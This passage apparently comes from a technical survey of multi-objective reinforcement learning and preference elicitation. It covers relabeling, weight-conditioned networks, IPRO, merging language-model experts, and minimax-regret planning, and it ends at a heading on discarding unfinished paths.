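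Coverage also depends on how fully the training uses its data. CAPQL, another weight-conditioned method, trains on each recorded step only with the weights under which the agent collected it. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026) added copies of the recorded steps with other weights, some close to the original ones and others matching what the episode had achieved. This is similar to step 3 of envelope Q-learning. With only 300,000 steps of training, hypervolume rose in five of six simulated robot tasks, although in one of the five the difference was within the noise. On the humanoid task, hypervolume rose from 0.5 million to 9.6 million and average utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

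On the sixth task, which uses a running robot modeled on a cheetah, hypervolume fell from 8.7 million to 6.0 million. Shianifar and colleagues suggest that aggressive relabeling didn't suit the task's rewards. Even where relabeling helped, the solutions were usually further apart, because the network reached new parts of the front without filling in the gaps. The researchers propose relabeling less near the end of training to close some of these gaps.

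Relabeling can't supply behavior that is missing from the data. This is a problem for developers who train only on existing records, such as logs from a system that operators have always run cautiously. *MODULI* (2025) reports that methods of this kind generalize poorly to preferences outside the range the records cover.

### Whether the networks obey the weights

A network can cover the front well and still respond wrongly to the user's weights. To check for this, De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran their weight-conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means a higher weight always went with a higher return, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a higher weight always went with a lower return.

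In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating the corpses of other snakes, so users who cared more about corpses generally got fewer. In the territory game, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.06. The correlations don't show whether the poor results come from the training or the task, because an objective that hardly conflicts with the others will give about the same return at any weight, even with a perfect agent. De las Heras Molins and colleagues list badly designed rewards, limits of the environment and problems in training as possible causes.

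Hypervolume can't detect such failures, because it depends only on the set of returns, regardless of which weights produced them. In both Snake and the territory game, the agent with no weight input had the higher hypervolume.

Normalizing objectives during training can also change what the weights mean. Developers often divide each objective's results by their spread before applying the weights, so that objectives with large numbers don't dominate. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* that, for one family of algorithms, this distorts the user's preference in a way that depends on the current policy. If the spreads all differ, only preferences for a single objective are unaffected. Suppose the hospital robot's results in one batch vary by 10 deliveries and 30 points of battery.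 Equal weights then act like weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the robot learns to sprint for a user who should have got Crawl. Rownak and colleagues avoid the distortion by applying the weights first and normalizing the total. D3PO and the humanoid controller normalize each objective separately, so a similar distortion may affect their weights.

Even when a network follows the user's preference correctly, a small change in that preference can change its behavior abruptly. With a weighted sum, the best policy for the hospital robot jumps from Crawl to Sprint when the weight on deliveries passes 2/3. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a different utility function, smooth Tchebycheff, which mostly emphasizes the objective furthest from its target. They prove that, under mild conditions and for problems small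 enough to list every state in a table, each preference leads to exactly one return vector, which changes continuously with the preference.

The simplest protection for developers who ask after training is to ask about outcomes. They can run the network at many settings, measure the returns from each, and let the user choose among them. The user then doesn't need to see the weights, and a reversed response like the one in Snake does no harm as long as some setting produces the outcome they want. Poor coverage is harder to work around, because developers can't offer the user a policy that the network never learned.

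### Searching the front box by box

Weight-conditioned networks don't show the developers how much of the front they have missed. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which is designed to measure this. IPRO divides the search for the front into a series of problems, each with a single objective and some constraints. It can also find policies like Steady, which no weighted sum selects.

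Suppose the hospital's developers don't yet know what the robot can do, and it may not choose between policies at random. IPRO would proceed like this:

1. The developers train one policy for each objective alone, which gives Sprint (40, −80) and Crawl (10, −20). No policy can make more than 40 deliveries or use less than 20 points of battery, so the rest of the front must lie in the box between the lower corner (10, −80) and the upper corner (40, −20).
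2. They search for a Pareto-optimal policy that beats the lower corner on both objectives, with more than 10 deliveries on less than 80 points. The search finds Steady (22, −50).
3. They rule out everything that Steady dominates, because no user would want it, and everything that dominates Steady, because Steady would not be Pareto-optimal if such a policy existed. Two smaller boxes remain, one between Crawl and Steady and one between Steady and Sprint.
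4. They search for a policy with more than 22 deliveries on less than 80 points. None exists, so they close that box. A search of the other box also finds nothing, and the front is complete after five searches.

Each search needs to optimize only one number. For example, the developers can maximize the sum of the returns while requiring each return to be at least its value at the lower corner. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues instead maximized a function based mainly on the smallest scaled improvement over the lower corner. They also reused one network across the searches by giving it the corner as an extra input.

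### Stopping early and asking then

The upper corner of each open box is the most favorable outcome that could still be undiscovered. After step 3, the upper corners are (22, −20) and (40, −50). The first matches Crawl's energy use with 12 more deliveries, and the second matches Steady's with 18 more. If one delivery counts the same as one point of battery, no undiscovered policy can be more than 18 better on any objective than the closest policy found. In general, with u for the upper corners and v for the policies found so far, the bound is

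max over u of ( min over v of ( max over i of (uᵢ − vᵢ) ) )

Röpke and colleagues prove that the bound never increases and that it approaches zero. They state it as a limit on distance in either direction, but it holds only for improvements, which are what matter to someone deciding whether to stop. On the quarter circle from the worked example, the bound is 0.29 once the policies at 0°, 45° and 90° are known. The policy at 21° differs from each of these by about 0.35 or more on some objective, but it is no more than 0.29 better than the closest one on any objective.

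The table shows IPRO's progress on the quarter circle, assuming that each search maximizes the smaller of the two improvements over the lower corner. After the first three policies, the searches find policies at about 15° and 75°, then 27° and 63°, then 34° and 56°.

| Policies found | Bound on what is missing | Actual worst loss for a weighted-sum user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 7.6% |
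| 5 | 0.26 | 3.4% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.9% |

The developers know the bound at every step but not the actual loss. For a user whose weights add up to 1, the loss in utility can't exceed the bound. If a possible loss of 0.19 is acceptable, the developers can stop after seven policies and ask the user to choose. The bound is much larger than the actual loss because it allows for a front that reaches the upper corners, so developers who wait for a small bound will usually train more policies than the user needs.

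The corners can also be used in questions. After step 3, the hospital could ask a busy ward whether it prefers Sprint to an imaginary policy with 22 deliveries on 20 points of battery. If it does, nothing in the box between Crawl and Steady can be better for this ward than Sprint, given any monotonically increasing utility function, and the developers can skip searching that box. Asking such questions is already a form of interactive selection, and Speziali and colleagues build their route planner on a version of IPRO guided by the user's answers.

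Completing the front to a tolerance of a tenth of each objective's range provably takes at most 10ᵐ − 9ᵐ searches for m objectives, which is 19 for two, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. Stopping early is therefore most valuable when there are many objectives.

The guarantee also assumes that every search succeeds whenever a suitable policy exists. Deep reinforcement learning can't ensure this, and a failed search may close a box that contains a good policy. If a later search finds a policy that contradicts an earlier result, IPRO corrects its records. But a mistake stays if no later policy exposes it, so with neural networks the bound is only an estimate.

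Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with envelope Q-learning and other methods on three tasks. They measured each method's gap, which is how much better the best solution it missed was than the ones it found. In Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades fuel against the value of the treasure it collects, two of the three versions of IPRO missed nothing. Envelope Q-learning had an average gap of 28.6, partly because a weighted sum can't select some of the solutions. In a mining task designed to suit weighted sums, envelope Q-learning did better, with a gap of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. In a robot-arm task with four objectives, the best version of IPRO had a gap of 2.8 and envelope Q-learning 11.4. IPRO needed more steps in the environment on Deep Sea Treasure and the robot-arm task because it learns one policy at a time.

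Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO without input from real users, using random increasing utility functions to represent simulated ones. They calculated the most utility that any simulated user would lose by choosing from the policies found so far instead of from the best front known from all methods. This measures whether the set contains a good policy for each simulated user, but not whether a person could find that policy by answering questions, or when they would prefer to stop the search.

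## Merging language models after the user has answered

The methods in the previous section train for every tradeoff a user might want. With language models, developers can often train one model per objective and combine the models after the user has chosen a tradeoff. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular purpose. When they fine-tune with reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that scores responses for a quality such as helpfulness.

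### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model for each reward. They then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine what a network computes. If θ₁ to θₘ are the parameters of the m fine-tuned copies, or experts, the merged model is

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₘθₘ

where the coefficients λ are at least 0 and add up to 1. For a user who puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two rewards, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times the first expert's value plus 0.3 times the second's. The merged model is no larger than a single expert and costs no more to run. Developers can also try several sets of coefficients on sample inputs and keep the merge that the user values most, which doesn't require the user's utility to be a weighted sum.

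Merging takes m training runs, one per objective, however finely users want to adjust the tradeoff. With four objectives, that means four runs, compared with 165 for the finer grid in the worked example.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. Rame and colleagues therefore state a condition, called linear mode connectivity. For every reward R and all coefficients,

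R(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ) ≥ λ₁R(θ₁) + … + λₘR(θₘ)

The right-hand side is the average reward from picking one expert at random, with probabilities λ. To meet the condition, a merged model must do at least as well on every reward. The hospital robot can't meet it, because none of its four policies does as well on both objectives as the coin toss between Sprint and Crawl.

The condition is more likely to hold when the experts start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

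To measure the cost of merging, they also trained models directly for various weightings of two rewards. They compared the two fronts by the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better:

| Task | Merged models | Directly trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

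Merging was about 8% worse on the first task, 1% better on the second and equal on the third. With a simulated walking humanoid, a policy trained directly for equal weights slightly outperformed the merged policies. In the captioning task, setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights was close to the best choice. Rame and colleagues tested only equal averages with four or five rewards, so those tests provide little evidence about users with uneven preferences.

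### Where averaging fails

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) found clearer gaps in a newer test, reported in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* They trained models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness. They then merged neighboring models to reach the weights halfway between and compared the results with models trained directly at those weights. Merging neighbors should be easier than merging two extreme experts, because neighbors are trained with similar weights.

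The merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by an average of 1.11 on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmlessness. Using the nearest trained model instead gave average differences of 1.06 and 2.32, so merging improved the match only on harmlessness. In five of the ten comparisons, the gap between merged and direct training was within the statistical uncertainty, but at a weight of 0.9 the merged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

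*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes failures of merging to training each expert on a single objective, which can make the experts drift so far apart that their average performs badly. It proposes training each expert on a mixture of all the objectives, with extra emphasis on one. With models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, this gave the best average performance of the methods compared and kept performance on every objective close to that of its specialist. However, the method repeatedly adjusts the mixtures, trains and merges, which presumably offsets some of the computation that merging saves. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and not reinforcement learning.

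### Combining outputs

Developers can also leave the experts separate and combine their predictions. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, compute the probability of each next token as

log p = log p₀ + α₁(log p₁ − log p₀) + … + αₘ(log pₘ − log p₀) + constant

where p₀ is the original model's probability, p₁ to pₘ are the experts' probabilities, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 10%, one expert doubles this and another halves it. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 10% × 2^0.7 × 0.5^0.3, or about 13% before the final rescaling.

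When applied to whole responses, this rule gives exactly the model that reinforcement learning would produce for the weighted sum of the rewards, if training penalizes departures from the original model and every expert is optimal for its own reward. Applying the rule token by token only approximates that model.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared the combined experts with models trained directly for three weightings of correctness and brevity on math problems. The combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. These experts had only 0.6 billion parameters. Combining outputs also requires running every expert for every token, which parameter averaging avoids.

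In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) used more experts and larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained 30 experts for general questions, 32 for writing prompts for an image generator and 15 for sleep coaching. For each task, they estimated coefficients from the feedback of five simulated users whose preferences had not been used to train the experts. The combined models achieved 83%, 88% and 72%, respectively, of the performance of models trained for each user. They also outperformed parameter averaging, even with tuned averaging coefficients.

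### Learning base rewards and then asking the user

The user still has to supply the coefficients, and few people could say how much weight they put on 30 qualities. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate them from comparisons. Their method, PReF, also learns the base rewards from data, so the developers don't have to define them. It assumes that each person's reward for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted sum of a few base rewards φ that everyone shares:

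r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λⱼφⱼ(x, y)

The probability that a person prefers response y to response z is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose the base rewards are brevity and formality, and the first response scores 2 higher on brevity and 1 lower on formality. A user with coefficients of 1 for brevity and 0.5 for formality has a reward difference of 1.5 and picks the first response 82% of the time. A user with coefficients of −0.5 and 0.5 has a difference of −1.5 and picks it 18% of the time.

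PReF works in three stages:

1. The developers collect judgments from many people on the same pairs of responses and arrange them in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds a few patterns that roughly reproduce the table. From this starting point, the developers train a network for the base rewards and fit everyone's coefficients at the same time, so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible.
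2. When a new user arrives, the base rewards stay fixed and only the user's coefficients are unknown. After each answer, the program updates its estimate and picks the next pair of responses, the one for which the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients matters most to the predicted choice. With 15 questions chosen this way, the predictions were as good as with more than 40 random ones.
3. The developers leave the language model unchanged. They can have it write several responses and return the one with the highest estimated reward for this user, or steer it toward higher-reward text as it writes.

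Shenfeld and colleagues measured how often the personalized responses won against the model's ordinary ones:

| Users | Comparisons answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with two assigned traits each | 5 | 77% |
| Same | 10 | 83% |
| Same | 20 | 85% |
| Based on PRISM, a survey of people in many countries | 5 | 76.7% |
| Same | 10 | 80.2% |
| 28 volunteers | 15 | 67% |

Language models judged every row but the last, where volunteers compared personalized responses with GPT-4o's. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison was 57% to 77%. The base rewards in that study came from simulated users, so rewards learned from real people might have worked better.

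The PRISM participants had also written instructions describing how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions won 61.9% of the time, less than PReF achieved with five comparisons. This supports the earlier worry that people find it hard to describe their preferences in advance.

Some users may not need to answer any questions. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidate responses without labeled comparisons from the user. On three datasets, the system matched the strongest of several methods that use such comparisons, including PReF.

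### From comparisons to a merged model

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a user's comparisons to decide how to average the experts' parameters. They start with a probability distribution over the user's weights that treats all rewards alike, update it after the user has made a set of choices, and use its mean as the merge coefficients. Before the user answers, all the experts are merged equally.

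They tested it with 29 experts for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. After 100 comparisons by simulated users, the personalized merge beat the equal merge in 92%, 77% and 64% of the decided cases. Even 10 comparisons brought some improvement on every task.

However, fine-tuning a separate model on each user's comparisons often worked better than merging. With the same 100 answers, the merge won 38%, 8% and 36% of the time against these individually trained models. With 500 answers, it won 58%, 16% and 49%. One likely reason is that a merge can express only the preferences that the experts cover, while individual training can pick up any preference that shows in the user's choices. Some of the simulated users had preferences outside the list of rewards.

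Even a perfect estimate of the user's weights might not give the best merge, because Shen and colleagues have to assume separately that the best merge coefficients equal those weights. If a merge misses the intended tradeoff, developers can use the estimated weights to train one more model directly. Shen and colleagues trained models this way for two simulated doctors in the radiology task, and the models' summaries beat those from a model trained with equal weights.

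### How cheap assembly affects the timing

If merging works well, two training runs are enough for any tradeoff between two objectives, whereas three rounds of questions take five runs in the worked example. Asking users early could save at most one of the two runs, if developers learn that nobody cares about one of the rewards and skip training its expert. As with any stored front, correcting a wrong answer takes no further training, and the user judges only finished models.

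Merging weakens the case for asking before training less. Training a model for one user takes one run, while the captioning experts take 21. If every run uses the same amount of compute, the experts use less in total only once there are at least 22 users. Shen and colleagues' comparison suggests that the individually trained model may also be better. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly when the exact behavior at a given weight matters.

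### Choosing the base rewards in advance

Users asked after training can only choose among combinations of the experts or base rewards that already exist. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this limit by leaving out one expert at a time and trying to reproduce it from the others. Before each attempt, they calculated a coverage score, which measures how well the remaining experts account for the missing reward on sample responses. An attempt failed on both of the study's measures if the combined model achieved less than half of the reward gain from direct training and behaved less like the directly trained model than the original model did. Three of the 23 attempts with good coverage failed on both, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. Increasing the strength of the combination didn't make up for missing experts.

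Chow and colleagues found a similar limit when they removed experts at random. Performance fell sharply with fewer than seven experts for general questions, five for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. But using more base rewards means estimating more coefficients for each user. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than six base rewards.

Developers who learn the base rewards from people, as in PReF, choose whom to survey and which responses to show instead of choosing the rewards directly. If none of the responses cite sources, for example, they can't learn from the survey that some people want citations.

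Developers can also check in advance whether two objectives conflict enough to justify asking users about them, by measuring how often they favor different responses. In a dataset with human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favored different responses in only 3% of response pairs, and training improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and conciseness favored different responses in 77% of pairs, and the trained models showed a clear tradeoff between them. The check was unreliable on a dataset rated by GPT-4, where it predicted that pairs of objectives would improve together, but the second objective got worse at every weight. This was apparently in part because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers.

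## Trimming a stored set of policies as answers arrive

Developers who train a set of policies in advance usually leave it unchanged while the user answers questions, but each answer makes some stored policies useless and makes others, which the set may lack, more relevant. If the developers know how the environment responds to every action, they can change the set between questions. Only the reward is then unknown, and a program can calculate the best policy for any given reward without trial and error, which is known as planning.

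### Feasible rewards and regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from the set R of all reward functions that fit what the user has said so far. They ask the user whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number b. Each answer rules out part of R. If utility is a weighted sum of known objectives, only the weights are unknown, and R is the set of weights that the answers allow.

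Let v(π, r) be the expected total reward of policy π when r is the true reward function. The regret of π under r is the difference between this and the total for the best policy under r. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret under any r in R, and minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

MMR(R) = min over π of ( max over r in R of ( max over π′ of ( v(π′, r) − v(π, r) ) ) )

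In the hospital example, with a weight on deliveries between 0.5 and 0.7, the minimax regret was 3 because the robot had to commit to one policy. Regan and Boutilier's definition also allows a random choice between policies. If the robot runs Sprint on a random one in six shifts and Crawl on the others, its expected regret is 2.5 at both ends of the range, and no other mixture has a smaller maximum regret.

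Regret also helps to choose the questions. The program picks a reward that is still very uncertain and that the current policy, or its strongest rival, collects often, then asks whether this reward lies in the upper or lower half of its remaining range. On random problems with 10 states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, Regan and Boutilier needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. The total width of the reward ranges was then still 68% of its starting value. Most of the reward function did not affect which policy was best, so the user never had to specify it.

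The drawback was computing time. The program has to recompute the minimax regret after every answer, and the exact calculation was feasible only for small problems.

### Possibly optimal policies

The formula for minimax regret compares π with every other policy π′, but most of these comparisons are unnecessary. For any feasible reward, the largest loss comes from comparing π with the best policy for that reward, which is by definition possibly optimal. Policies that are not the best under any feasible reward can therefore be left out of the comparison without changing the result. Regan and Boutilier (2010) use this to speed up the calculation in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. They call possibly optimal policies "nondominated", which is a narrower term than Pareto-optimal. For example, the hospital robot's Steady policy is Pareto-optimal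 but dominated in their sense.

With a list of the possibly optimal policies, the program can calculate minimax regret by repeating two steps. It keeps a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward and a rival policy, and finds the policy whose largest loss across those pairs is smallest. Then, for each possibly optimal policy, it finds the feasible reward at which that policy beats the current choice by the most, and adds the pair with the largest margin to the list. When that margin is no larger than the current choice's largest loss across the pairs already listed, the program has found the minimax regret. On small random problems, this took about a tenth of the time of the earlier exact method.

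The time for the second step grows with the number of possibly optimal policies, which can be very large. Regan and Boutilier counted them in random problems with 64 states:

| Dimensions of the unknown reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal policies (average) | 2 | 10 | 760 | 6,116 |
| Time to find them all | 1 second | 5 seconds | 20 minutes | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on only two features of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11.

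Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found the possibly optimal policies much faster, with an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to their number. But that number can still be too large. Their random problems with 64 states and four reward dimensions had 10,697 such policies on average. An approximate version of the algorithm came within 1% of the true minimax regret after finding 842 of them, which took about half a minute. This suggests that most of the policies have little effect on minimax regret.

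### Storing part of the set

The 2010 method therefore stores only some of the possibly optimal policies. The πWitness algorithm takes a stored policy and looks for a change to one action in one state that would produce a policy better than every stored one under some feasible reward. If it finds such a change, it adds the best policy for that reward to the set. It works first on the policies that brought the largest improvements, and the developers can stop it at any time.

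In problems with 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours. Each calculation of minimax regret then took less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough for a conversation with a user.

To say how far a partial set S can be trusted, Regan and Boutilier define its value error:

ε = max over r in R of ( best value of any policy under r − best value of a policy in S under r )

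This is also the most that a user could lose by having to choose from S. When the program uses S to calculate regret, it underestimates the best policy's value by at most ε under every reward. It therefore underestimates every policy's maximum regret by at most ε, so the error in minimax regret is also at most ε.

Regan and Boutilier also prove that the policy the program chooses has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the true minimum. The reasoning in the previous paragraph gives a tighter limit of ε, as long as the program can choose any policy. It can here, because the stored policies serve only as rivals for calculating regret.

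These guarantees are useful only if the developers know ε, and πWitness doesn't calculate it.

### Changing the set between questions

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) solved this problem and also began to adjust the set during questioning. The quarter circle from the worked example shows how both parts work. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the stored policies at 0°, 45° and 90° have utilities w, 0.707 and 1 − w. The 90° policy is the best of the three when w is below 0.293, the 45° policy is best from there to 0.707, and the 0° policy is best above that.

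Within each of these regions, the utility of the best stored policy follows a straight line, while the best achievable utility is a convex curve. The gap between them must be largest at a corner, where two regions meet or where R ends, so the program needs to calculate the best policy only at the corners. At w = 0.707 the best policy is the one at 22.5°, with a utility of 0.765, so ε is 0.058. The gap is the same at w = 0.293 and zero at both ends of R.

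Now take the user at 30°, for whom w is about 0.63. One cycle goes like this:

1. The program calculates minimax regret with the three stored policies as rivals. It chooses the 45° policy, which has a maximum regret of 0.293. Adding ε gives a guaranteed limit of 0.351. If the developers can accept this, they stop and deploy the policy.
2. Otherwise, the program asks whether w is at least 0.5, which amounts to asking whether the user prefers the 0° policy to the 90° policy. The user says yes.
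3. The program removes all weights below 0.5 from R.
4. It prunes stored policies that are no longer best anywhere in R. The utility of the 90° policy is now at most 0.5, always less than that of the 45° policy, so it goes.
5. The program fills the free place with the best policy at the corner with the largest error. This is the policy at 22.5°, and ε falls to 0.016.
6. It calculates minimax regret again. The choice is now a policy at about 20.5°, with a calculated regret of 0.064 and a guaranteed limit of 0.080.

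If the program had kept the original three policies, the limit after the same answer would have been 0.122. The new set is no larger, so the next calculation takes about as long, but its policies are concentrated where the user's weights might be.

Pruning is often quick because the program records the reward for which it first found each policy. If that reward is still feasible after the user's answer, the policy may still be optimal and needs no further check. The program can also prune and add policies in the background while the user thinks about the next question. If it hasn't finished when the answer arrives, it can continue with the older set, whose value error is larger but still valid.

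### Results with and without adjustment

In tests on 20 random problems with 128 states, the new algorithm cut the value error to well under 1% of the initial error after 500 policies and close to 0.1% after 2,000. The first few policies account for much of this drop, because the initial error is measured with no policies stored. The algorithm found the complete set faster than πWitness on the smaller problems, but this advantage narrowed as the reward gained dimensions.

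Regan and Boutilier tested the full cycle on a model of a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The task has 14 steps. At each moment the system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. A stronger prompt is more likely to work but takes away more of the person's independence. The reward has 12 unknown dimensions, covering the value of finishing the task and of making progress, and the penalties for delay and for each kind of prompt. A caregiver would have to supply these values.

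The researchers made the initial set small enough for the program to calculate minimax regret in one second, which left it with less than 5% of the possibly optimal policies. They gave the program 10 seconds after each question to adjust the set, and compared this with leaving the set alone:

| Guaranteed limit on regret, as a share of the initial limit | Questions with a fixed set | Questions with an adjusted set |
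|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 35 | about 12 |
| 18% | about 40, with no further progress | not stated |
| 0% | never | about 60 |

When it adjusted the set, the program needed about five simple questions per unknown dimension to find a policy and prove it optimal. The adjustment saved the user more than 20 questions in reaching the 20% limit, and it used computing time that would otherwise have been idle.

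These figures are provable limits, and the policies may have been better than that. The limit for the fixed set includes that set's value error, which the researchers didn't reduce during questioning, so some of the difference between the columns comes from a looser limit rather than worse policies. The test also seems to have used simulated answers. A real caregiver might find it hard to say whether the penalty for a prompt should be above or below a certain number. Regan and Boutilier suggest comparing summaries of what happened, such as how many prompts a person received, but they didn't test this.

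If a user answers wrongly, the program removes the true reward from R and may then prune the policy that the user wants. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, protect against small mistakes by allowing a margin. When a user says they prefer outcome x to outcome y, their program keeps any weights under which x is no more than δ worse than y. To recover from larger mistakes, developers using Regan and Boutilier's method could keep the pruned policies on disk, since policies slow the calculation only while they are in the active set.

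### Is the preparation worth it?

The program may spend hours finding policies before the user has answered anything. Regan and Boutilier argue that this work usually has to be done only once, while minimax regret has to be calculated after every answer, with the user waiting. The same initial set can also serve other users, as long as it covers the range of rewards they might have.

Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016), in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, tested how the cost is shared among users. They computed an approximate set once and then searched it with questions to each of 50 simulated users. For comparison, they used interactive value iteration, which puts its questions inside the planning process and starts again for every user. The problems had 128 states, and both methods found policies of similar quality:

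| Reward dimensions | Method | Questions per user | Computing time for 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stored set | 2.5 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | Questions while planning | 18 | 502 seconds |
| 3 | Stored set | 16 | 14,567 seconds |
| 3 | Questions while planning | 42 | 350 seconds |

With two dimensions, the stored set took less computing time than planning from scratch once there were at least seven users. With three dimensions, it would take more time for any number of users, because searching the set took 229 seconds per user and planning from scratch took seven seconds. Most of the search time probably went into choosing informative questions from a set of 154 policies. The preparation still saved each user 26 questions, which may matter more than four hours of computing.

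The initial set may not need to be large. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who prepares k policies and picks one after learning which of several possible environments is the real one. The environments can differ in their rewards, just as users differ in their preferences. In all six types of problem tested, adding a second policy reduced minimax regret more than any later addition, and in two of them it eliminated the regret. Similarly, on the quarter circle, the worst loss falls from 0.293 with one policy to 0.064 with two, at about 20.5° and 69.5°. However, the test problems had only 5 to 18 possible environments, and finding the best small set is NP-hard, even for k = 1.

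### Using the schedule without a known model

Developers using reinforcement learning can also prepare a coarse set first and refine it during questioning, but guaranteeing the error takes much more computation than it does with a planner. To measure ε on the quarter circle, the program had to find the best policies at both corners, 22.5° and 67.5°. A planner can calculate these quickly, but reinforcement learning needs two more training runs, one of them for a policy that this user will never want.

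The developers can get a weaker guarantee without extra training by using the ceiling from Kim and colleagues' work on small sets of language models. With best utilities of 0.707 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1, the ceiling at w = 0.707 is 0.828, so the value error is at most 0.121. This bound is about twice the true error, and it requires the stored policies to be optimal for their own weights. They can then wait for the first answer and train only the policy at 22.5°.

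A change in the environment would also undermine the guarantees. The program stops asking when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the choice among currently achievable policies. If the dynamics change, a reward that didn't matter before may become important, and the pruned set may lack the policy that is now best. Zilberstein and colleagues faced this problem in donor heart allocation, where organ supply, patients and clinical practice all change. They therefore asked participants about hypothetical outcomes, whether or not a current policy could produce them. They learned the weights from about 40 questions per participant before optimizing a policy. That policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. If the dynamics change, the developers have to optimize the policy again, but they can reuse the weights.

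## Questions placed inside path search and value iteration

Regan and Boutilier's planner has a set of complete policies before it first queries the user. Some exact planners query the user earlier, while they are still building their solutions. This can save a lot of computation, because one answer may rule out an unfinished solution and every way of completing it. It can also waste the user's time on comparisons that turn out not to matter. Path search mainly illustrates the saved computation, while value iteration, a standard method for planning in Markov decision processes, mainly illustrates the unnecessary comparisons.

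### Why the number of paths explodes

Suppose the hospital robot has to travel from the pharmacy to a ward. The corridors form a graph in which junctions are nodes and corridors are arcs, and each arc has a cost vector giving the minutes and battery charge it uses. A route's cost vector is the sum of its corridors' vectors, and lower values are better. With a single objective, a planner needs to store only the best route to each junction. With two, one route to a junction may be quicker and another may use less battery, so the planner has to keep both and extend each.

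The number of Pareto-optimal routes can double at every stage. Suppose a building has three sections in a row, and the robot can cross the first for 1 minute or 1 point of battery, the second for 2 minutes or 2 points, and the third for 4 minutes or 4 points. The eight possible routes, written as (minutes, battery points), are (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on up to (7, 0), and all are Pareto-optimal. If the pattern continues, ten sections give 1,024 Pareto-optimal routes and 20 sections give more than a million. Yet a user who wants to minimize a weighted sum of minutes and battery points never needs more than two of them. The quickest route is best if minutes have the larger weight, the route that uses the least battery is best if battery does, and all the routes are equally good if the weights are equal.

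### Discarding unfinished paths

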